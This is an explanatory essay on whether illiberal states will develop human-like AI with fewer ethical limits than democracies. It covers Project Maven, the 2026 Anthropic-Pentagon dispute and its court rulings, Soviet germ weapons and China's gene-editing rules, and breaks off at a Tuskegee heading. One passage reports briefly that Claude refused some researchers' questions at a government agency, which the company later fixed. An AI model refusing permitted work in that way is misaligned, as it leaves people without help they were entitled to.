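# Whether illiberal states will pursue human-like AI without the ethical restraints of liberal democracies

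## The argument and what it means by human-like AI

Many politicians, technology executives and military strategists believe that illiberal states will pursue human-like AI with fewer ethical restraints than liberal democracies. A liberal democracy is a state with competitive elections, independent courts, a free press and rights that bind the government. In an illiberal state, the rulers face no effective limit from rights, courts or free elections. People who make the claim usually have China in mind, but it also covers Russia, the Gulf monarchies and North Korea. They usually add that democracies should not hold back if their rivals will not.

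Alexander Karp, chief executive of Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, made the argument bluntly in a New York Times guest essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023). He rejected calls to halt the development of the most advanced AI, writing that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about technologies with military uses but "will proceed." He criticized software engineers for hesitating to do military work, citing the Google employees who protested in 2018, before the company let a Pentagon contract lapse, and the Microsoft employees who objected to an Army contract a year later. He complained that many such engineers will write code to place advertisements but not software for the Marines. He also disclosed that Palantir has a stake in the debate.

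Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, used the argument against Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical (a formal papal letter) *Magnifica Humanitas* called on governments to regulate AI in May 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*, reported Thiel's reply that September that the Chinese Communist Party would not listen to the pope but some Americans might, so the encyclical in effect worked for the party. Thiel conceded in the same interview that his wording was perhaps too harsh, but he stood by the point, according to AGI's *Thiel attacca il Papa sull'IA* (2026).

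The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, applied the same reasoning to weapons in the summer of 2026. Charles Camosy, a columnist who opposes autonomous weapons, quoted an AEI report in the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026). According to the report, neither a treaty, the pope nor Congress will "put this genie back in the bottle", and the United States can only choose between developing such weapons on its own terms and developing them on an adversary's terms in a crisis. Camosy did not give the report's title, but it is very probably the one on "killer drones" by John Ferrari and Dillon Prochnicki, which AEI released at about the same time. If so, it is a slightly odd example of this reasoning, because Ferrari and Prochnicki, as summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Killer Drones* (2026), blame American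 slowness on a purchasing system designed for fixed platforms and on service cultures that resist change, and hardly at all on ethical restraint.

### The steps of the argument

None of these writers spells out every step. Assembled from what they and others have written, the argument runs as follows:

1. Liberal societies hold that every person has dignity, a worth that forbids treating him or her merely as a means or an object.
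2. The institutions of those societies, such as courts, parliaments, churches and a free press, turn this belief into limits on technology.
3. Illiberal states lack the belief, the institutions, or both.
4. So illiberal states will build human-like AI that liberal democracies refuse or delay.

Advocates then add a separate inference:

5. So liberal democracies must not hold back.

The fourth step is a prediction and the fifth is advice, so a person can accept the fourth and still reject the fifth. Camosy comes close to doing this. He admits that a country that renounces autonomous weapons may well lose ground to Russia, China or armed groups, but replies that not every act serving a legitimate military goal is permissible.

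*The West’s strength might be its weakness in our AI-driven world*, an Australian newspaper column from Scott Morrison's time as prime minister, gives the fullest treatment of the starting point about dignity. In it, McGuinness drew on Joseph Henrich, a scholar of human societies who uses the term "moral universalism" for the compassion and tolerance that people extend, through their laws, to strangers. Henrich considers this trait a key to the West's prosperity. McGuinness worried that autocrats could turn it against the West, and a Russian émigré data scientist told her that ethics in AI reminded him of "unilateral nuclear disarmament". Karp instead traces American reluctance to a complacent feeling that liberal democracy has already won, and to the politics of what he calls coastal elites. If he is right, that reluctance owes less to a belief about persons than the argument assumes, and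 it could disappear without anyone changing their mind about dignity.

The words "or both" in the third step also cover two different situations. In one, neither the rulers nor the public see anything wrong with, for example, a machine that picks out people to kill. In the other, the public objects as strongly as any Western public would, but no court will hear the objection and no newspaper will print it. The government may behave the same way in either case. The difference matters when the rulers have their own reasons to listen to the public, because only in the second situation would they hear objections. Rulers can also have their own reasons to press ahead. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, has suggested that authoritarian armies will hand decisions to machines because they distrust their soldiers.

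### Four meanings of "human-like"

Karp's essay begins with language models that seem to reason and ends with software that selects targets. These are different technologies, and "human-like AI" covers both, as well as two others.

AI can match general human ability. AI that can do most intellectual work at or above the human level is called general AI. An everyday example is an assistant that fills in a tax return and then plans a week of school lunches, though nobody built it for either job. Karp described an early form of this ability in GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, which worked out how to stack a laptop, a bottle and a nail on top of nine eggs.

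AI can present itself as a person. Companies sell companion services that imitate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Such a service might be a phone app that remembers your sister's name, asks how her operation went and tells you that it missed you.

A third sort of AI replaces human judgement about people, and it need not resemble a human being. One example is bank software that rejects a loan application no employee has read. The extreme case is an autonomous weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision.

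Finally, AI might have a mind. Someone who deletes a chatbot after a year of conversation might wonder whether it lost anything. Pope Leo's answer, in an October 2026 address, was that "machines are tools, not persons." UNN's *Machines are tools* (2026) reports that he also warned against granting AI systems rights or legal personhood.

The claim can be true of one kind of human-like AI and false of another. For example, a ruler might want weapons that never disobey and also fear private conversations that he cannot monitor. He would order autonomous weapons without qualms but regulate companion services more tightly than any democracy would. His weapons policy would support the claim and his companion policy would contradict it, so neither is enough to generalise from.

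A strong doctrine of human dignity does not obviously protect machines that might have minds. Leo's version firmly classes machines as things, and a society that agrees with him has no reason to limit what it does to them for their own sake. If democracies lack that restraint, illiberal states can hardly have less of it, so the claim identifies no difference between them on this point.

### Three reasons to hold back

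A government or company may refuse or limit a technology for very different reasons. *Ethical restraint* means refusing a technology because it would wrong someone. *Prudential restraint* means refusing it because it might harm whoever builds or uses it. *Political control* means rulers limiting a technology to protect their own power.

Opponents of autonomous weapons often give ethical and prudential reasons together. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reported a joint statement by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. They called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line", which is an ethical reason. In a post on X in October 2026, Leo valued a reliable system above a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control.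 This is a prudential reason, which even a general with no interest in morality could give.

Advocates of robot soldiers argue that they will make fewer mistakes than humans and so spare civilians. If they are right, almost nothing remains of the prudential objection, but Camosy's objection still applies. Drawing on just war theory (the tradition of moral rules on when and how to fight), he holds that only a human being may judge who counts as a civilian and how much force is proportionate.

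McGuinness's column gives an example of political control. Fergus Hanson, then director of cyber policy at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told her about a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Chinese users what their dream was and later said its own dream was to move to America. Hanson doubted that the Chinese government would be comfortable with "unfettered AI". A government that takes such a chatbot offline still removes it from use, even though it isn't doing so to protect anyone's dignity.

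The claim is about ethical restraint, but the prediction in the fourth step is about what states will build, and any of the three kinds of limit can stop a state from building something. China could therefore have fewer ethical restraints than the United States and still not build what the United States refuses to build. Even a large number of Chinese AI regulations would not show that China's rulers have ethical scruples about AI, because the regulations may exist to protect the party.

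This matters most for general AI, because the main fear about it is prudential. Karp mentions an open letter for a six-month pause, with more than 33,000 signatures, and a commentator who expected that a too-powerful AI would kill every human being. A dictator would have reason to fear that outcome too. Although Karp is impatient with debate and dismisses one kind of restraint, he wanted guardrails that limit how far AI programs can connect on their own to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control.

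### Fewer restraints, and restraints on whom

Advocates often speak as if illiberal states had no restraints at all. The émigré in McGuinness's column thought that autocratic governments pursue effectiveness in AI unconstrained by ethical concerns. Bär's *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity*, a theologian's response to the encyclical, summarizes Thiel's view similarly, saying that authoritarian states develop AI without restraint while democracies constrain themselves needlessly. A single ethical restraint in China or Saudi Arabia would refute the claim that illiberal states have none. The claim that they have fewer restraints than democracies is much harder to refute, but also harder to establish, because it requires evidence about both sides. It could also be true by so small a margin that little would follow from it.

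On weapons, democracies do not look especially restrained. The US National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body, wrote that military powers both large and small are pursuing autonomous weapons, and it did not exempt democracies. Camosy, citing the broadcaster CNBC, wrote that Foundation, a company that makes AI-directed robot soldiers, had tried them out in Ukraine and planned front-line tests with the US military within months. *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (The Blaze, 2026) predicts that the United States will field autonomous systems whether or not the public debate is ever settled satisfactorily.

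In the United States, restraint has often come from companies and their employees, and the state has sometimes opposed it. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), took this as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The episode fits the argument in one respect, because a company in a liberal society could openly refuse its own defence ministry. But the argument compares states, and here the state wanted fewer limits than the company did.

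The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Congress requires the secretary to report and explain any change to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. This requirement doesn't prevent a change, but it makes one visible, which is more than most illiberal states offer.

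An illiberal state can impose strict rules on companies and none on itself, so a law on what chatbots may say to teenagers is not evidence of what the army is buying.

### Regime type as a scale

"Illiberal" is a matter of degree. China is a one-party state in which no opposition can compete for national power. Russia holds elections with several parties but keeps serious challengers off the ballot. Saudi Arabia is a monarchy without an elected national legislature. These states differ in who can block the ruler's decisions and in how much AI the country can build for itself, so a finding about China does not carry over to the other two. How illiberal a state is can also change over time, as in Hungary after 2010, when Viktor Orbán's majority wrote a new constitution and narrowed the constitutional court's powers while elections continued.

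AI surveillance shows why dividing states into liberal and illiberal camps is misleading. A report from the National Endowment for Democracy, a US foundation, summarised by Democracy Digest in 2022, found the most dystopian uses in closed autocracies, above all China. But it also warned of risks in every type of regime and noted that vendors from both democracies and China sell the tools. The report expressed particular concern about "swing states" that mix democratic and autocratic tendencies, where new surveillance powers could tip the balance towards illiberal government. In these states the technology may change the regime, a possibility the argument overlooks because it assumes that influence runs only from the regime to the technology.

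A democracy can also loosen its limits while its elections and courts continue, so any comparison of American with Chinese restraint should specify the period it covers. Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, reports in *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has expressed disdain for "stupid rules of engagement" meant to reduce civilian harm and has overseen the dismantling of work to prevent such harm. President Trump has called warnings about AI risk a "hoax" and argued that the United States must keep its lead over China, according to the International Business Times UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026).

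### The opposing view

Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, Georgetown University researchers who were then serving in the Biden administration, replied to the general worry in their 2022 book, *The New Fire*. According to Democracy Digest, they find it too fatalistic to believe that AI will favour autocracies because autocrats are not held back by ethics. They argue that the outcome is still open and that democracies can agree on shared norms for the technology, bring it into their armies and intelligence agencies in ways that preserve democratic values, and draw on an "innovative ecosystem" that can determine where AI goes next. Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist at an Australian institute for ethical AI, made a similar point to McGuinness, saying that open societies attract the best people and produce the new ideas.

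Much of the argument survives this reply. Buchanan and Imbrie can grant that autocrats have fewer scruples and still deny that this wins them the contest. They dispute the assumption that restraint is a handicap, which Karp and Thiel need for their advice but do not defend at any length. However, Buchanan and Imbrie's confidence in democratic innovation is a forecast from 2022, and an autocracy that can copy or buy what open societies invent might not need to invent much.

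## How moral objection becomes a limit on technology

The argument's second step holds that the institutions of liberal societies turn a belief about dignity into limits on technology. An objection to software that picks out people to kill, for example, has to get through roughly five stages before it limits anything:

1. People who might object learn that the technology exists or is on its way.
2. They can speak and organise.
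3. Some body that is able to refuse takes their side, such as a legislature, a court, a funder, a company or a company's employees.
4. A rule follows, so that the refusal outlasts the quarrel.
5. Somebody enforces the rule, against the government as well as against companies.

Objections fail at all of these stages in democracies too. The claim needs only that they fail more often in illiberal states.

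### What open and closed societies have at each stage

In a democracy, reporters, leakers, legislators and litigants reveal military projects, sometimes with the law's help. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future military technology with Elon Musk among its leaders. Three watchdog groups sued under a law that requires federal advisory committees to open their meetings and records to the public. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that on 23 November a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's emails, text messages and drafts. The Pentagon had already promised to keep them, but Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reported that the judge regarded this as a request for trust without verification. The lawsuit continues,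 and so far the public has seen very little of the project's work. The same autumn, President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information, which may make it harder for Congress to get that information.

All armies keep secrets, but China has no opposition legislators who can ask about a weapons contract and no newspapers independent of the Communist Party that can print a leaked one. Foreign researchers have learned a lot about Chinese surveillance from tenders that police departments post online, but a Chinese citizen who published the same findings at home would take a serious risk.

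The Chinese authorities often tolerate people speaking out but rarely tolerate them organising. In 2019 Chinese programmers used GitHub, an American code-sharing site, to protest against working from nine to nine, six days a week. Several Chinese browsers blocked the page. Two years later China's highest court declared such schedules illegal. The programmers' anger may well have helped bring about the ruling, but officials decided when to act on it, and it was directed at companies.

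In a democracy, the legislature, courts, research funders and large companies can each refuse to support a technology independently. China has these bodies too, but the party leads the public ones and keeps branches in most of the big firms. Expert advice partly takes the place of refusal. In 2019 the science ministry set up a committee of scholars and industry researchers on AI governance, which published ethical norms two years later. Officials have also listened to wider opinion, and the internet regulator invited public comment on its draft rules for AI companions. Chinese scientists have objected openly too, condemning a colleague who announced gene-edited babies in 2018. But advisers can only try to persuade officials, and have no vote to stop them from pursuing a weapon they want.

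A closed state may do better than a democracy at writing rules, because its leaders don't need to win over a divided legislature. They can also enforce rules strictly against companies, and citizens can sue companies that break them. Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, sued a wildlife park that made its season-ticket holders use face recognition, and in 2021 a court ordered the park to delete his data. He could not have brought a similar case against the army, because China's Administrative Litigation Law allows citizens to sue government bodies but excludes acts of state in national defence and foreign affairs.

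American courts hear cases about defence, although they often defer to the government. Two disputes, one over drone footage and one over a language model, show how much an objection can achieve in the United States.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military data, at first by picking out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. In the spring of 2018, news of the work spread through the company and into the press. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to withdraw from the project, and some resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms.

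The objection had passed through four stages within months, without help from Congress or the courts. It never reached the fifth because nobody outside Google could enforce the company's promise.

The Pentagon lost a supplier but kept the project. Meyer (2023) reports in *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex* that Palantir took over the work. He also recalls that Karp advised employees who disliked the company's military contracts to leave. Karp wanted people "on the side of the West". If other military suppliers hire the same way, objectors will gather at companies that already refuse military work, leaving few at the companies that do it.

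The software that grew out of the project now does far more than sort drone footage. Palantir sells it as the Maven Smart System, a platform for battlefield analysis and command that helps identify military targets. The US military and NATO's operational command use it, and Poland's defence ministry signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. A month earlier, Poland's ombudsman had asked the ministry how it assesses the privacy risks of working with Palantir. Any answer the ministry gave is not public.

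For more than six years, Google's pledge kept one of the world's strongest AI developers from building weapons, though not from selling cloud computing to the military. The company could end the pledge simply by editing a web page, and in February 2025 it removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Two Google executives explained in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI development amid growing global competition, which is close to Karp's reasoning. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 2026 Google was one of eight companies whose AI the Pentagon had agreed to use in classified systems.

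### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each demanded

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 went further, because the government found another supplier and also tried to punish the one that refused. The most detailed account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

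American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

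In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The following January Hegseth ordered his department to put such a clause in all its AI service contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic defended its limits on weapons and surveillance on different grounds. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. Harris and Cho quote the company's warning that today's models would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. This restraint is largely prudential, and a sufficiently reliable model would remove the reason for it. The company gave an ethical reason for the surveillance limit, calling the mass surveillance of Americans "a violation of fundamental rights". But that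 limit protected only Americans. The argument about liberal democracies starts from the dignity of every person, and neither limit extended that far.

The two sides met on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Officials normally apply the supply chain label to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The two threats seem inconsistent, because Hegseth would be labeling Claude a danger to national security while claiming the power to compel its supply as essential to national security.

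Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next day Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he formalized the designation under two laws.

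### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each law had its own route of appeal. It won in California, where Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. Lin wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called the decision a disgrace and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

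In August Lin made the result permanent. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had misapplied a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. Several facts led her to this view:

- The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for about two years while giving Anthropic high security clearances.
- Nobody there raised a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers.
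- Michael's memorandum justifying the designation complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here".

By then the government had also dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that the company cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she found that several agencies had taken no final action against the company.

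In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The court weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

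The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had no hostile motive, or that the law in the California case requires one. The court read the law in its own case as requiring only a reasonable belief that the product might fail the military when it mattered. The dissenting judge thought both laws require malice.

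The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The California record makes both look weaker. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. That is true of every company that sells AI to the Pentagon. On this reading, Anthropic differed from the others mainly because it had imposed limits and defended them.

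On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that no company could keep a promise of safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

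That request was still pending at the last reports before December 2026, so the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its supply chain. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two limits in the California record. The break was slow and incomplete. The military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, and other parts of the government worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that is good at finding security flaws.

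### What a company's refusal can achieve

In both disputes the restraint came from private citizens and companies. Congress passed no law against what the Pentagon wanted to do with Claude, and no court ruled on whether a machine may decide to kill. Lin's decision protects Anthropic from punishment for objecting, but she accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, so the decision does not protect the limits.

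OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a message to his staff, Amodei reportedly dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". A company's refusal can stop a weapon only if no rival is able and willing to build it, and by 2026 several American companies could supply a good enough model. A refusal may still cause delay or leave the military with a worse product, which is why Mythos gives Anthropic some bargaining power.

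Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, doubts that companies should set such limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks those who answer to the public should set the terms of war. He has a point, since nobody elected Amodei and a company with worse values could use the same power to block a justified operation. But his argument supports only dropping Anthropic as a supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with, and not forbidding an unrelated contractor to buy Claude for its accounts department.

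Thayer's argument also weakens the case for racing. If only elected officials' decisions count as a democracy's restraint, the United States showed very little restraint here for Karp or Thiel to complain about.

Still, the refusal led to a public court case in which the negotiating emails became evidence, so a member of Congress who wants to write the two limits into law can see what each side said about them. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did retired officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges. In the appeals court, Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government. Anthropic also survived, although Lin's order shielded it from much of the damage. It had feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but in November it listed its shares at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion.

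### Could anyone have refused in China or Russia?

A defender of the claim can accept that American restraint is private and easy to get around, but still argue that hardly anyone in a closed society could have refused as Amodei did. Amodei turned down the defence secretary, told the public why and took the government to court twice. China's National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to assist state intelligence work, and no independent court would hear a company's complaint about it.

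Even milder criticism can bring punishment. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had halted the share listing of Ant Group, his payments company, and he stayed out of public view for almost three months. Although he had said nothing about weapons or surveillance, other executives would have understood that refusing to work on either might also bring punishment.

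The clearest Russian case is Pavel Durov, founder of the social network VKontakte. By his own account, the security service demanded in December 2013 that he hand over data on the organisers of protest groups in Ukraine. He refused, lost control of the company within months and left the country. He could publish the demand but had no legal way to keep his company.

Chinese companies sometimes give moral reasons for refusing military uses of their products. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, saying it did not want its products used in combat. Later that year Unitree, which makes robot dogs, joined five Western companies in a pledge not to arm their general-purpose robots. But DJI was turning away customers abroad, and despite Unitree's pledge, the Chinese army in 2024 showed a robot dog carrying a rifle that observers identified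 as a Unitree model. Neither company is known to have refused a demand from its own government.

Nothing like the Google employees' letter has come to light from a Chinese or Russian company working on military AI, but this is weak evidence that their engineers have no objections. Censors can delete a petition before anyone abroad sees it, and an engineer who quietly turns down a job at a missile company leaves no public trace. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in all nine countries surveyed, including China. The evidence therefore gives more support to the claim that closed societies lack the means to refuse than to the claim that their people lack scruples.

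## What earlier technologies show

If closed societies lack the means to refuse a technology, the history of older technologies should show it. Germ weapons, gene editing, medical experiments and attacks on civilians in war all raised the question of what one may do to a human being, and enough time has passed to see what governments decided.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest case for the claim. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme, which dated from the Second World War. His order, in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, renounced lethal and incapacitating germ weapons and confined research to defensive purposes such as immunization. Britain proposed a treaty, which the Soviet Union at first opposed but accepted in 1971. Governments signed the Biological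 Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. It forbids states to develop, make, keep or pass on such weapons, but American and Soviet negotiators had removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection.

According to Leitenberg (2014), in a statement to the US Congress titled *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971, just before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. Once the convention came into force in 1975, the programme violated it. Between 40 and 50 facilities took part, under the ministries of defence, health and agriculture and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight were reserve plants, which together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare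 for war.

An accident nearly exposed the programme. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) later mapped the victims' homes and workplaces and found that most lay in a narrow strip running downwind from a military microbiology facility. Livestock had died farther along the same line. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the city's party chief during the outbreak, conceded the military's responsibility only in 1992, after Russian newspapers had published about a dozen articles alleging a cover-up. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), he said he had not spoken earlier because "nobody has asked me about it."

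The whole programme came to light when the director of one of its main institutes defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew of the programme while he was telling them it did not exist. Yeltsin admitted in January 1992 that it existed and promised to abolish it, but he kept the officials who had run it. That September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visits, but it let the talks on how to do so drag on until they collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg testified in 2014. In April 2025 the US State Department still had concerns about Russian research, and about work in China, North Korea and Iran, according to The Washington Times (2025).

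It is less clear that the two governments differed in their scruples. Nixon's stated reasons were largely practical. He said germ weapons could have unpredictable and uncontrollable consequences, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and germ weapons were just as hard for it to control, so the same reasoning should have led it to the same conclusion. Leitenberg attributes the Soviet programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and officials of the commission that oversaw weapons production. Military officials habitually lied to the Politburo about the programme, and hardly anyone outside this circle knew enough to ask what the weapons were for. In the United States, by contrast, Congress and the press had been asking hard questions about chemical and germ weapons since 1968,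 when thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah.

Before 1969 the United States had itself developed germ weapons for a quarter of a century, and nearly every line of research in the later Soviet programme had an American forerunner. Until mid-1971 the United States also used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that it was secretly continuing its offensive work. Leitenberg, who interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that these false reports did not affect Soviet leaders' decision to expand their own programme.

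### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

China's best-known scandal in biology is harder to classify. On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A journalist at MIT Technology Review had found his trial in a public Chinese register the day before. A third edited baby followed. Several American scientists had known of his plans and also kept them secret.

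China's health ministry had already banned the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction in 2003, but breaking the rule carried no criminal penalty. *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* (Li, 2026) explains that China relied on administrative rules and ethical guidelines. In practice, much depended on ethics boards, and He Jiankui got around them by forging their approval, according to press reports collected in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*.

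On 30 December 2019, after a closed trial, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to the official report carried in Yicai Global's *He Jiankui Gets 3 years for Illegal Human Embryo Gene-Editing* (2019). The court had to use the general offence of illegal medical practice because China had no specific offence for editing the genes of human embryos. He was released in April 2022. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, reported that he and two accomplices are barred from working in assisted reproduction or applying for research funds.

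The legal changes came in several layers:

- The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. The provision stands among the code's rules on personality rights.
- Since 1 March 2021 the Criminal Law has made it an offence to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The maximum sentence is seven years.
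- In July 2024 the science ministry issued an ethical guideline that calls any clinical research on heritable gene editing "irresponsible and not permitted", as Wei (2024), in *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*, reported.
- The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued a regulation on testing new biomedical technologies in people and bringing them into medical use, which took effect on 1 May 2026. It covers gene editing and bars research that raises major ethical concerns, while promising approved projects a decision within 20 working days.

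On paper, China is now stricter than the United States, where no federal statute makes it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Congress uses the annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial. Germany has had a criminal ban since 1991, so democracies differ from one another on this issue at least as much as they differ from China.

Enforcement is harder to judge. Li finds that several departments share oversight, which leaves gaps, and that investigators struggle to gather evidence about such specialised experiments. In Times Higher Education's *China ‘must close gene editing loopholes’* (2023), Joy Zhang of the University of Kent warned that privately funded researchers could bypass rules written for publicly funded ones. The 2026 regulation appears to narrow that gap, since it applies to clinical research in general, but it is too new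 to have much of an enforcement record.

Zhang also complained that censorship of the affair had prevented a debate on research ethics that China needed. Li's survey of 1,080 people gives some idea of the effect. Only 12 per cent of respondents with a high school education or less had heard of the gene-edited babies, and even in the best-educated group the figure was 44 per cent. Experts and officials made the new rules with little public involvement. The officials had their own reasons to act, because Beijing treats gene editing as a strategic industry and the scandal had embarrassed it abroad. An illiberal state can evidently impose severe limits on a technology it badly wants. But He Jiankui was a private offender who had deceived the authorities, and the government lost little by punishing him. His case is therefore almost no evidence of how China would treat a military programme of its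 own.

### Tuskegee

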